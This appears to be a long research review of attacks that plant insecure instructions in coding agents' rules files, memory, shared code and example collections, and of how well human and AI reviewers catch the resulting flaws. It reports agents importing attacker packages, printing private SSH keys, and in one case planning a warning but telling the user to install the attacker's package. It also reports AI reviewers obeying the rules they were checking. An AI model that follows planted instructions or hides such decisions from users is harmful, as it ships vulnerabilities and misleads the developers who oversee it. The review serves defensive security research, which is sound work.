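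Error messages stopped more attacks than the agent's suspicion did. Wang and colleagues had deliberately not installed the packages in advance, because that would have made the attack easier. Those 33 imports might have worked on a computer that already had the package, for example as a dependency of other software. Claude Code wrote the attacker's import at some point in 60 of the 87 sessions (69%). That is an upper limit on the success rate with the packages already installed, since the agent might have become suspicious later.

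The 22 sessions in which the agent cited the instruction resemble what Santos de Moura and colleagues found, where Claude Code openly gave the file as its reason. That explanation helps a developer who reads it and knows that the package is wrong, but to anyone else it looks like a normal project decision. In the published example of an agent that recognised the attack but obeyed, the agent planned in its reasoning to warn the user, but its final message gave no warning and told the user to install the attacker's package.

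### Why the two results differ

Differences between the models explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Both studies ran OpenCode with a DeepSeek Flash model, version 4 in one and 4.1 in the other. This setup imported the attacker's package in 83% of tasks when given the package instruction, but its code did not become consistently less secure when given the advice against checks. The Claude Code setups differed more, since one used Sonnet 4.6 and the other used the newer Sonnet 5.5.

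The instructions differed in how precisely they specified the code. An agent can follow the package instruction by changing one line, which the researchers can then look for. The advice against unnecessary checks leaves the agent to judge which checks are unnecessary. If it drops several harmless checks and keeps the one that prevents the crash, it has obeyed the file, but the security test will show no effect.

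A specific request was not enough by itself, however. Wang and colleagues also tried two hand-written versions of the package instruction. With these, the code imported the attacker's package in only about 15% and 14% of tasks on average, compared with 79% for the version their program developed. Similarly, in Dhuri's tests, an agent added an invented package in one of 45 runs when an ordinary project file (not the rules file) recommended it. Santos de Moura and colleagues refined their files in a preliminary run but did not search automatically for the most effective wording, so a more determined attacker might have had more success.

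The tasks explain another part of the gap. All 36 tasks in the first study were set in real projects, where even the tuned package instruction worked only about 19% of the time. Still, an effect of 19 points would have made about seven of the 36 tasks insecure in each comparison, which a sign test could detect if few tasks changed the other way. The largest net loss was three tasks, so the advice against checks probably had less effect than the package instruction, even in real projects.

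No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. Measuring how much each contributes would require testing the same agents on the same tasks with both kinds of instruction, each in hand-written and tuned versions.

Agents have also often run harmful commands contained in a rules file. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that Cursor did so in 67% to 84% of attempts in its automatic mode, and GitHub Copilot in 41% or 52%, depending on the model. Both were set to run commands without asking the developer. Like the other rates for harmful commands, these do not measure how often an agent writes flawed code.

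### Tests of the four flaws

Neither October study tested login checks, hardcoded credentials or security headers, and the package study covers only one way of sending data out. The closest experiment on another kind of leak appears to be in *Bad Memory*, by Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026). They planted a rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that required every new Python file to contain code that reads and prints the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. The rule included an official-sounding reason. The developer had asked for an unrelated route-finding algorithm.

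Printing a key doesn't send it to an attacker, but output often ends up in logs that other people can read. The researchers ran each model ten times in a single session. In a second experiment, also repeated ten times, they gave the agent the first task, then an unrelated one, and then another algorithm to write, so that any changes the agent had made to the project carried over.

| Agent and model | Single session | Repeated test, first algorithm | Repeated test, second algorithm |
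|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns measure the same thing, so Haiku's fall from 80% to 60% shows how much results from ten runs can vary. The zeros are uncertain too. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each refused in all 20 runs that began with the first algorithm, but a model that complied 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of refusing in all 20.

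Haiku did worse the second time because the project already had a file with the key-reading code. Gadgil and colleagues explain that seeing existing code that followed the rule made the agent less suspicious of it. If a flaw can spread this way, deleting the malicious rule may not be enough, because the code it produced would still be an example for new files.

The agents also differed in whether they removed the rule from the file. Opus refused to follow the rule but left it in place in all ten repeated tests, so a weaker model could find it in a later session. GPT-5.2 had removed it by the end of every test, which probably explains why that model stopped complying. GPT-5.5 had removed it in eight of the ten. Unlike a refusal alone, removing the rule also protects later sessions.

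Models that refused an obviously harmful rule accepted others that looked routine. In the same study, Opus installed an outdated package with known security flaws in nine of ten runs when a project preferences file called for it, and GPT-5.5 did so in eight. The rates for the key and the package aren't strictly comparable because the researchers put the two instructions in different files. But GPT-5.5 also imported the attacker's package in 39% to 98% of the tasks that Wang and colleagues gave it, depending on the package. These models seem to recognise code that reads a private key as dangerous but treat the choice of a package as the project's decision.

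It is unclear which of these two reactions a rule about logins would get. "Do not verify the signature" is a plain request for a flaw, but a rule stating that a gateway has already verified every request could be true. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes an experiment with login tokens, though not with rules files. Researchers tampered with the benchmark that a self-modifying agent used to improve itself, so that the agent could pass only by switching off the signature check on JSON Web Tokens. The agent then wrote the same flaw into its code for most of the new tasks it was given, although those could be solved with the check in place. So an agent can learn to leave out this check, but the study does not show how often a sentence in AGENTS.md would cause one to do so.

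Such an experiment could use the tests shown earlier for the four flaws. A researcher would have an agent add a page to a small web application with no rules file, a harmless one or a malicious one, and would then request the page without a valid token. If a malicious rule raised the share of unprotected pages from 5% to 20%, about 75 runs under each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

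Agents usually leave security headers out of new applications even without a malicious rules file, so an experiment on headers would have to start with an application that already sends them and count how often the agent deletes or weakens them while working on another task.

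## Experiments with insecure instructions planted elsewhere

Besides rules files, coding assistants use saved notes about the user, the project's existing code and examples from outside collections. Researchers have tested the effects of insecure content in each of these. Their studies cover more kinds of flaw than the experiments on rules files, and several found larger effects.

### Insecure preferences in long-term memory

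Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini have long-term memory, which lets them save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. Chen and colleagues studied what happens when one of those facts is an insecure coding habit. In their scenario, which involves no attacker, a developer who knows little about security mentions a shortcut while debugging, and the assistant stores it as a preference.

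The researchers took programming tasks from two collections that test security. SALLM has 100 Python tasks covering 45 CWE types, and CWEval supplied 94 tasks in C, C++, Go and JavaScript. For each task, they identified the code pattern that caused the flaw in a known insecure solution, then stored a memory with a preference for that pattern, giving ease of debugging as the reason. One memory recorded a preference for SHA-1, an outdated method of fingerprinting data. Each assistant wrote three programs per task in separate sessions with the memory, and three more with the memory feature switched off.

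The team tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in July and August 2025, and Qwen 3.5 Plus and Grok 4.2 between March and May 2026. Their main score is the chance that at least one of $k$ programs for a task is vulnerable. If $c$ of the three programs are vulnerable, the score is

$$\mathrm{Vul@}k = 1 - \binom{3-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{3}{k}$$

The researchers average this over $k = 1, 2, 3$. A task with one vulnerable program out of three scores 33%, 67% and 100% for these values, or 67% on average, so the scores are higher than the share of vulnerable programs.

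| Average score without → with the insecure memory, rounded | ChatGPT | Gemini | Qwen | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python (100 tasks) | 60% → 73% | 63% → 74% | 61% → 64% | 64% → 69% |
| C (31 tasks) | 49% → 60% | 86% → 93% | 38% → 74% | 49% → 89% |
| JavaScript (23 tasks) | 49% → 75% | 83% → 88% | 59% → 91% | 51% → 91% |

The score rose for every assistant in every language, by between 2.7 and 50.3 points. The largest rise was in Qwen's Go code, from about 49% to 99%, though there were only 19 Go tasks. Gemini's scores in languages other than Python were already too high to rise much. Qwen and Grok barely changed in Python but rose by more than 30 points in the other languages. The Python tasks came from a different collection than the others, so either the language or the tasks could explain the difference.

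The code usually still worked. The share of programs that passed the functional tests rose in most settings, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed a problem.

The researchers never tested a harmless memory by itself, so some of the rise could come from having any stored preference. They did test whether harmless preferences weaken the effect of an insecure one. With up to 14 of them stored alongside it, ChatGPT's Python score stayed between 73% and 74%. This suggests that an insecure line in a rules file might also keep its effect among ordinary ones, although 14 short preferences are a mild test because a typical file has several hundred words.

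The insecure memories also led the assistants to produce new kinds of flaws. In Python, each assistant produced 31 of the 45 CWE types without the memories and between 36 and 39 with them. Most of the added types involved encryption, keys, security settings and certificate checks. For example, ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen used broken cryptography (CWE-327) only when they had the memory. Chen and colleagues suggest that models normally write this sort of code safely because public code follows standard practice and safety training reinforces it, and that a stored preference can override both.

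### What the assistants told the developer

Two of the researchers read all the Python answers from ChatGPT and Gemini to see whether they warned about the flaw or mentioned the stored preference. They also ran the tasks with the same preference placed in the user's message. This is closer to how a rules file works, since Claude Code and Codex pass the file to the model in a user message.

| Assistant and place of the preference | Programs with a flaw | Flawed programs with a warning | Programs with a flaw and no warning | Answers that mention the preference |
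|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, none | 53.0% | 22.0% | 41% | 0% |
| ChatGPT, long-term memory | 64.0% | 27.6% | 46% | 2.3% |
| ChatGPT, user's message | 61.3% | 67.4% | 20% | 56.3% |
| Gemini, none | 55.0% | 13.9% | 47% | 0% |
| Gemini, long-term memory | 70.3% | 15.2% | 60% | 10.3% |
| Gemini, user's message | 62.0% | 57.5% | 26% | 57.3% |

With the memory, the share of flawed programs rose by 11.0 points for ChatGPT and 15.3 for Gemini, while the warning rate rose by only 5.6 and 1.3. A flawed program was still slightly more likely to have a warning with the memory than without it, so the figures don't quite support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the memory weakens the models' tendency to warn. The fourth column, which multiplies the first two measures, shows the practical problem more directly, as programs with a flaw and no warning became more common by about 5 points for ChatGPT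 and 12 for Gemini.

Only 2.3% of ChatGPT's answers and 10.3% of Gemini's mentioned the memory, so most developers would not have learned why the code looked as it did. Answers that mentioned the preference did not always follow it. In a task about checking a message's signature, ChatGPT noted the stored preference for a weaker comparison in a comment but used the safe one.

The same sentence in the user's message raised the share of flawed programs by 8.3 and 7.0 percentage points, less than the memory did. The assistants mentioned the sentence in more than half of their answers, and warnings became so common that flaws without a warning fell to about half their usual rate. When the researchers put the sentence in the system prompt instead, it raised the share of flawed programs by similar amounts (7.4 and 8.0 points), but only about 40% of flawed programs had a warning.

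If rules files work like these prompts, they would change the code less than a memory would and leave more traces. In the experiment by Santos de Moura and colleagues, Claude Code named the planted file in about two thirds of its final messages, not far from the 56% and 57% in this study. But the prompts here contained one short preference next to a short task, and a line in a long file that an agent read an hour earlier may get less attention.

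Each increase of 7 to 8 points could also be due to chance, which can produce differences of up to about 8 points with 300 programs in each condition if the programs are independent. All four differences were increases, so a real effect is likely, but its size is uncertain.

### Names in shared code

An attacker can also influence an assistant without writing any instruction. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) edited shared code without changing its behaviour, mainly by renaming variables. In their scenario, the attacker can commit changes to the project and waits for a colleague's assistant to read the altered code.

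For each task, a program searched for a combination of new names that made the model write working but vulnerable code. Across eight models, it succeeded on an average of 52.26% of the tasks that the model had previously solved securely, and on 66.67% for the most susceptible model. The flaws belonged to 17 CWE types. In the three cases the researchers examined closely, the model had left out a protective check without adding anything that looked wrong.

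Each model's rate is based on about 9 to 13 tasks, because the test collection has 25 Python tasks and the models solved only 36% to 52% of them correctly without an attack. The search for names that work took thousands of queries per task on average, so the rate shows how often a patient attacker with a copy of the victim's set-up can find such names, not how often renaming causes a flaw. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old, and the prompt told them to follow the style of the surrounding code. The researchers did get GitHub Copilot to write code vulnerable to database attacks after renaming one variable. They reported this to GitHub and believe it has since been fixed.

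Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NameTrap*, tried a related attack on coding agents. Their attacker publishes a Python file whose variable and function names suggest, for instance, that some data is already trusted. The file works normally and contains no flaws or instructions. A developer then asks an agent to finish an incomplete part of the file.

The researchers used only files where an agent, given the original names, had avoided the target flaw in all ten attempts. With the attacker's names, six agents running the same Qwen model wrote the flaw in 22.5% to 56.0% of attempts. For other models, the rate ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini to 75.0% for Gemma-4-31B, both in OpenCode.

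The original files scored 0% because of how the researchers chose them, so zero is not a fair baseline. A file that leads to the flaw in 7% of attempts has a 48% chance of producing no flaw in ten attempts. Neutral new names, which led to the flaw in 6.6% of attempts on average, and random names, at 11.8%, are better baselines. The attacker's names averaged 31.1%, so their wording added about 20 to 25 percentage points. The researchers also counted only renamed files that had already produced the flaw in a trial run, which raises the measured rate further.

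On the same targets, the XOXO method succeeded in 2.1% of attempts. It had only 200 queries, compared with thousands in its own study, but the difference in success rates still suggests that names with a relevant meaning work better than names that merely confuse the model.

The two studies mean that a naming convention in a rules file cannot be assumed to be irrelevant to security, although neither team tested conventions written there. They also show why the cause of flawed code may be hard to find. An investigator who regenerates the code with and without a suspicious rule may see no difference because the influence is in the code the agent read.

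### Planted examples and flawed neighbours

Some assistants search a collection of code examples and put the best matches into the model's context. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, added 85 insecure examples (0.7% of the total) to a collection of 12,053 safe ones. Each planted example was a working function for one request the attacker expected, with one chosen flaw and a comment that falsely described the code as safe.

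The search returned the planted example among its top three results for all 85 requests. Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B each reproduced the flaw in 68 cases (80%), and Code Llama 13B did so in 79 (93%). When the researchers replaced the planted examples with their safe originals, Code Llama still wrote the flaw in 25 cases, so the planted examples raised its rate from 29% to 93%.

The false comments made little difference. Code Llama reproduced the flaw in 79 cases with them and 77 without, so it was mostly copying the code. A language model judged which programs were vulnerable, and the results depended on which model was the judge. GLM-5.1 found the flaw in 80% of Qwen's programs, while a smaller model found it in all of them. All three code-writing models are small, and two are several years old.

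The planted examples had much less effect on requests that the attacker had not anticipated. The search returned a planted example for 8 of 50 such requests, and the model wrote the flaw in 6. A rules file doesn't depend on a search because the assistant loads it for every task, but a general instruction still has to influence code that the attacker could not foresee.

The most recent evidence comes from an experiment without an attacker. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy flaws that are already in a project. In one part, which had 96 tasks, agents built a web application in a folder that held other, unrelated applications. When those applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure results was on average 3.4% lower than in an empty folder.

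In the other part, agents filled in missing code in five real C and C++ projects, where careless code would cause a memory error. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was more or less secure. The share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. The study didn't test these tasks without similar code, so some of that gap may come from secure code helping the agents. All the agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse with insecure examples.

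When the researchers asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar code in the project in 76.5% of cases. The agents could usually see the problem but had not looked for it while writing the code.

This copying makes a flaw more likely to keep spreading after someone deletes the malicious rule that produced it, as the test by Gadgil and colleagues suggested.

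### The channels compared

| Channel | What the researchers planted | Form | How specific it was | Flaws measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory (Chen and colleagues) | A preference for an insecure choice | Natural language | Named the choice that would fail each task's test | 45 CWE types in Python, 31 in other languages | Score up by 2.7 to 50.3 points |
| Shared code (Štorek and colleagues) | New names in working code | Code | Searched separately for each task | 17 CWE types appeared | 52% success on tasks solved securely before |
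| Third-party file (Chang and colleagues) | Names that suggest data or commands are trusted, or old methods are needed | Code | Aimed at one type of flaw | Command injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography, unsafe loading of data | 31%, against 7% with neutral names |
| Example collection (Gadey and colleagues) | One insecure function per expected request | Code with false comments | One flaw in one function | Ten CWE types | 93%, against 29% with safe examples (Code Llama) |
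| Existing project code (Sun and colleagues) | Insecure versions of similar code | Code | Same kind of flaw as the task invites | Seven web flaw types and memory errors | 35.4-point gap in C and C++; 3.4% fewer secure web results |

The last column mixes different measures, so readers can't use it to rank the channels. A success rate after thousands of searches can't be compared with a change in the average result of three ordinary runs. The models also range from small ones that run on a laptop to the strongest public agents of late 2026.

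### Named choices and general advice

The memories in Chen and colleagues' study raised the number of flaws, whereas the general advice against safety checks in the planted rules files had no consistent effect. One likely reason is that the researchers took each memory's insecure pattern from a flawed solution to the same task, so a model that followed the memory would usually fail the security test. The general advice let the agent choose which checks to drop, so it could follow the advice and still pass.

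A study of harmless conventions supports this explanation. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the rules file specified one convention and the existing code used another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, did so in 86.4% of its choices. The advice against checks had no consistent effect on that same model. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway.

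The two exceptions were conventions about storing amounts of money and about configuration, where Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices. Storing money the wrong way causes calculation errors, so the model may be less likely to follow an instruction when the choice has evident consequences. It could also be less likely to follow a rule about login checks.

In the C and C++ experiments of Sun and colleagues, as in the rules-file study, agents wrote missing code in real projects, and the researchers tested it for memory errors. Insecure code nearby had a large effect, but written advice to leave out checks had no detectable effect. Sun and colleagues chose places where similar code existed, so the effect they found may be larger than in an average task.

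Other differences could also explain the results. Chen and colleagues tested chat assistants on short, self-contained programs, with no project to read and no existing code to copy. The preferences they tested came from the user, and models may give those more weight than a file from the project. Even a specific preference did not always have a large effect, since the same preference in a prompt added only 7 or 8 points in Python. An effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed in any one rules-file comparison.

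### How far the evidence reaches the four flaws

The SALLM tasks for authentication bypass include missing logins (CWE-306) and unverified signatures (CWE-347). But the 100 tasks cover 45 types of flaw, so each type has only two or three tasks on average, too few for a useful rate. The web flaws that Sun and colleagues tested include two that are related to authentication bypass but different from it, poor protection of stored passwords (CWE-522) and letting a logged-in user do things they shouldn't (CWE-863).

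None of the four assistants hardcoded credentials in the SALLM tasks for that flaw (CWE-798), even with a memory that recorded a preference for doing so. These tasks are too few to show that models resist such a preference, particularly since assistants often write weak fallback keys without any encouragement.

The closest results on code that sends data out concern skipped certificate checks, which can let data reach an impostor. Chen and colleagues found that new flaws clustered in this area, among others. Gadey and colleagues also planted a flaw that lets an outsider make the server send requests to addresses of their choice (CWE-918), and all three models reproduced it in 10 of 10 cases. This flaw can expose internal data, but only if someone exploits it.

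None of the five studies tested whether an assistant would remove or weaken a security header.

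## What reviewers see and what they miss

Reviewers can catch a malicious rules file by noticing the bad instruction when the file changes, or by noticing a flaw in the code that an assistant later writes because of it. They usually get only one chance to spot the instruction. Every change the assistant makes is another chance to spot a flaw, but by then reviewers are looking at the code and not at the instruction behind it.

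### The change to the rules file

The most detailed evidence on the first chance comes from Yang and colleagues, who examined 2,870 pull requests that changed rules files in 2,246 projects. In 71.9% of the requests, no review comment judged the content of the rules file. In 721 requests, neither a person nor an AI reviewer commented at all. In another 949, reviewers discussed only other parts of the change. The other 1,200 drew a comment on the rules file, but in about a third of them no comment assessed the file's content. People tended to approve without giving reasons, while AI reviewers often wrote a summary that contained no judgement.

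These changes are easy to overlook because of how they arrive. In 69% of the requests, the rules file came with changes to other files, typically four and most often code. In 67%, the request only added text, usually a whole new file. When someone edits an existing rule, the diff can show that it used to require a login check and no longer does. In a new file of several hundred words, a rule that loosens the check is one line among many, and the reviewer has no earlier version to compare it with. AI helped write the change in at least a third of the requests, and in 148 of those an AI was also the only reviewer.

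Reviewers who read the file rarely mentioned security, which came up in under 2% of comments from both people and AI reviewers. Reviewers are more likely to catch a politely worded harmful rule by asking whether it should exist at all than by looking for security problems. People asked that question in 3.9% of their comments and AI reviewers in 0.2%.

The team then tested whether AI reviewers would do better when explicitly asked for a review. They gave Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode the full project for 446 of the requests and checked how many of the 1,912 concerns raised by people the agents also found. Codex found 1.3%, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they found only 6.9%. No agent found more than one of the 38 security concerns.

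These rates measure agreement with human reviewers, so the agents got no credit for valid concerns that the reviewers missed. A third of the human concerns were about missing content, such as a prerequisite that the file should have listed, and overlooking a gap is different from overlooking a harmful line. Nobody had planted an attack in any of these files. An agent might do better with an openly hostile rule, since DeepSeek's model described the forceful advice against safety checks as an attack in a third of its sessions. The agents ran on models from the first half of 2026.

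The 71.9% figure is biased in the other direction. The study covers only requests that come from projects with more than 100 stars and have at least one comment from someone other than the author. This leaves out requests that a maintainer merged without comment, so the share of rules file changes that nobody examines is probably higher.

An AI reviewer working in the proposed version of a project loads the new rules file as its own instructions. Yang and colleagues report several cases in which the reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to be checking. An attacker could exploit this by writing rules for the reviewer as well as for the AI that writes the code, unless the review tool takes its rules from the version that the maintainers have already accepted.

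### How often people find a flaw in code

If a malicious instruction gets past the other defences, the remaining one is the review of each code change. Reviewers of ordinary code seldom discuss security. *SeRe* (2026), a collection of security-related review comments, cites a study of the Chromium browser in which about 1% of review comments concerned security. That figure alone doesn't show whether reviewers missed flaws or had few to find. Finding out takes an experiment with known flaws.

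In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 people, most of them working developers, reviewed a change of about 140 lines that contained one security flaw. For 80 of them, it was SQL injection, a textbook flaw in which a visitor's text becomes part of a database command, and 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 reviewed code that accepted a quantity without checking for negative numbers, which a user could exploit for their own benefit, and only 14 (21%) found the flaw. The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and 7 found the missing check, but 15 people never found the SQL injection and 45 never found the missing check.

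Both flaws come from trusting a user's input, and reviewers could see the code for both, but only one looks like a known attack. The other, a quantity without a lower limit, is like a page without a login check because the reviewer has to notice that a line is missing.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether instructions help reviewers find security flaws. Their 150 participants reviewed a change to a registration page that had two flaws. It wrote the user's password and email address to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method.

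| Instructions to the reviewer | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None about security (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security flaws (41 people) | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist (35 people) | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change (41 people) | 46% | 68% |

Asking for a security review raised the share of the two flaws that reviewers found from 12% to 54%, and adding a checklist brought no measurable further gain. The paper's "eight times more likely" is a ratio of odds; the share itself rose about four and a half times. A team can therefore improve its reviews with a one-sentence request, though about half the reviewers who got that request still missed a password being written to a log.

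Several participants who missed a flaw said they had been checking whether the code was well organised. One assumed that someone else would carry out a separate security assessment, and another assumed that the choice of method could be configured elsewhere in the software. Both assumptions are often correct, but a reviewer can't test either by looking at the diff.

The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code with no deadline and no colleague waiting. Reviewers at work know their project better, but they also have more to read. Neither experiment included a flaw that a reviewer could confirm only by opening another file, so the results probably overstate how well reviewers catch such flaws.

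People may also be less careful when the code comes from an assistant. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which 76 people worked with a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend MD5. Warnings did not overcome the participants' reliance on the assistant. The user study in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) found that developers with a tampered assistant were more likely to use vulnerable code, whatever their security expertise.

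### How often AI reviewers find one

AI reviewers have improved quickly. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested an early version of Copilot's review feature on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code. It made fewer than 20 comments, most about spelling or style. One collection contained a cookie without the setting that restricts it to encrypted connections, a flaw similar to a missing security header, but Copilot's two comments on that collection only corrected spelling.

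By July 2026, the best agent found most of the ordinary bugs it was tested on. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents CRBugBench, a benchmark of changes to popular open-source projects that each introduced a bug a person later found and fixed. Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of 1,000 changes. Opus 4.6, from February, did so in 47.7%. The agents did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of files, and on bugs that were not visible in the diff. On two large company projects, where more of the bugs depended on other files, performance fell by up to 25.5%.

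The strongest test of whether AI reviewers catch security flaws is SecPRBench, presented in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It contains 265 real code changes that introduced a vulnerability into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The review agents saw each project as it was at the time of the change and were not told that there was a flaw. The eight models tested found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and four of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, found about three quarters. All eight missed the same 23 flaws.

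In 68% of the misses, the agent commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem, so fixing that problem would leave the flaw in place. The agents found nearly three in four memory errors but only about half of the logic errors. They found about 70% of flaws whose cause lay in one file, but under 40% of those spread over five or more. The 265 changes all come from C, C++ or Rust projects, a different kind of software from the web pages discussed here. However, most login flaws are logic errors, and they often involve several files.

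MalPR-Bench comes closer to the web flaws because it covers eight groups of programming languages and labels the cases where the flaw is a missing check. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored reviewers separately on whether they blocked a bad pull request and whether they named the actual flaw. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked 9 of the 14 requests with a missing check but named the flaw in only 3. Of all 31 requests that it reviewed, 24 had the evidence in the files that the request touched, and CodeRabbit named the flaw in 16 of them. It named the flaw in none of the other 7, where the evidence was elsewhere.

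To prove that a check is missing, a reviewer has to show that the project normally requires it, for instance by finding a similar page that has it. Developers tested their own review tool on 12 missing-check cases. When it saw only the diff, the tool blocked one case with GPT-5.5, for the wrong reason, and none with DeepSeek. With its full collection of related code, it blocked 6 with GPT-5.5 and 5 with DeepSeek. The developers also designed the test, and 12 cases are few, but all ten changed verdicts went from not blocking to blocking.

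Agents can miss flaws even with access to the whole project. The same team let a Codex agent search freely in three cases where the proof was in a comparable page elsewhere. It blocked the request in four of six runs but never named the flaw. In CRBugBench, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and described the bug correctly in 56.2%. The agents in *VulContextBench* (2026) also opened most of the security-critical code but left it out of their reports.

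### Why a flawed change looks plausible

When an assistant follows a planted rule, the colleague who reviews its code sees the changed lines, a title and a description. The rules file is not among the changed lines because it was added earlier, perhaps in a pull request that someone else approved. If it is a personal file or came from a dependency, it may never have been in a pull request.

The pull request description may also pass on the attacker's argument. AI assistants often write these descriptions, and if the malicious rule came with a reason, the assistant can repeat that reason as a fact about the project. Reviewers tend to believe such statements. In one CRBugBench task, a code comment and the pull request description both stated what a condition was meant to do, but the condition did something else. Every model examined approved it.

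The colleague then has to judge the change itself, and each of the four flaws has an innocent explanation.

| What the diff shows | Ordinary explanation | Fact that would settle it | Where that fact is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page joins the list of pages that need no login | A monitoring service has no account | What the page reveals or permits | In the code of the page |
| A signing key gets a fallback value | Newcomers can start the program without any setup | Whether the live server has a key of its own | In the server's settings |
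| An error report gains a field | Developers need the details to find a fault | What the field contains, and who owns the receiving account | On the server and at the outside company |
| A security header disappears | The web server already sends it | What the web server is set to send | In the web server's settings, sometimes in another project |

The last column explains much of the difficulty. A careful reviewer can read every changed line and still lack the one fact that matters. Looking it up takes a few minutes and perhaps a question to another team. The innocent explanation is usually true, so reviewers who have checked ten times without finding a problem have a good reason to stop.

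Passing tests add to the impression that the code is sound. In the second experiment with developers, the researchers told the reviewers to assume that all tests passed, although the code had two security flaws. AI reviewers could test the code's behaviour themselves but rarely do. In CRBugBench, running code made up 8% of their steps, while reading and searching made up 75%.

### Three changes that open one page

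An invented online shop shows how this works over several weeks. One function in the shop's program controls access. It requires visitors to log in and lets only administrators open addresses that begin with `/admin/`.

```python
# access.py, before the three changes
@app.before_request
def check_access():
    if request.path == "/login":
        return
    user = current_user()
    if user is None:
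        abort(401)
    if request.path.startswith("/admin/") and not user.is_admin:
        abort(403)
```

The web server in front of the program accepts requests for `/internal/` addresses only from the company's private network. The shop has one such page, `/internal/health`, which shows the word "ok".

In the first week, an assistant proposes a change to let the monitoring service read the health page without an account:

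```diff
  # access.py
-     if request.path == "/login":
+     if request.path == "/login" or request.path.startswith("/internal/"):
          return
```

The reviewer knows that monitoring services have no accounts and that outsiders can't reach these addresses. A strict reviewer would ask for the change to cover only the one address instead of everything under `/internal/`, but nothing else is there, so the change is safe when the reviewer approves it.

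In the third week, the company moves its monitoring service to the cloud, so its requests no longer come from the private network:

```diff
  # web server settings
  location /internal/ {
-     allow 10.0.0.0/8;
-     deny all;
      proxy_pass http://shop;
  }
```

The reviewer rightly takes a second look at the removal of `deny all`. The only page at these addresses is the health page, and a stranger learns nothing from its "ok". The reviewer may also assume that the program has its own login check, but that stopped being true in the first week.

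In the fifth week, someone asks the assistant to tidy up the staff tools. It moves the page where administrators issue refunds:

```diff
  # admin.py
- @app.route("/admin/refunds", methods=["GET", "POST"])
+ @app.route("/internal/refunds", methods=["GET", "POST"])
  def refunds():
```

Changing "admin" to "internal" in the refund page's address looks like only a rename, and "internal" sounds at least as private. The diff doesn't show that the old address was the page's only protection, so a reviewer can miss that anyone on the internet can now issue refunds.

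The tests don't expose the flaw. One logs in as an administrator and issues a refund. It fails at the old address, so the assistant updates the address and the test passes. Another checks that a stranger who requests the old address, `/admin/refunds`, gets the code 401. That test still passes without an update, because `check_access` refuses strangers before Flask reports that the page no longer exists.

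The reviewers in this example were not careless, and the three changes could happen without an attacker. A planted rule would make these changes more likely by describing the internal addresses as already protected, which was true until the third week. The rule would not appear in any of the three diffs.

Reviewers can find the mistake by checking the whole project against the rule that every address except the login and health pages must refuse visitors who have not logged in.

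| State of the project | Addresses open to any stranger | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | `/login` | Yes |
| After the first change | `/login` | Yes |
| After the second change | `/login`, `/internal/health` | Yes |
| After the third change | `/login`, `/internal/health`, `/internal/refunds` | No |

The rule has to name the two exceptions by their full addresses. Exempting everything under `/internal/` would repeat the shortcut from the first week and miss the refund page. A program can apply such a rule after every change, whereas a person would have to rebuild the list from three files each time.

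### The case for relying on review

Attackers face several obstacles in code review. GitHub now warns about hidden characters, some agents name the rules file in their final messages, and a rule that keeps producing the same flaw leaves a visible pattern. The best AI reviewers also find about three quarters of the security flaws in a demanding test.

A plainly worded rule doesn't trigger GitHub's warning. An agent's final message goes to the developer who made the request, and a reviewer sees it only if someone copies it into the pull request. Even then, a note that the code follows the project's rules is more likely to reassure the reviewer than alarm them.

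The argument from patterns is better, and a small calculation shows how far it goes. Suppose that a planted rule causes five flawed changes, and that reviewers catch each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{at least one caught}) = 1 - (1-p)^5 \qquad P(\text{all caught}) = p^5$$

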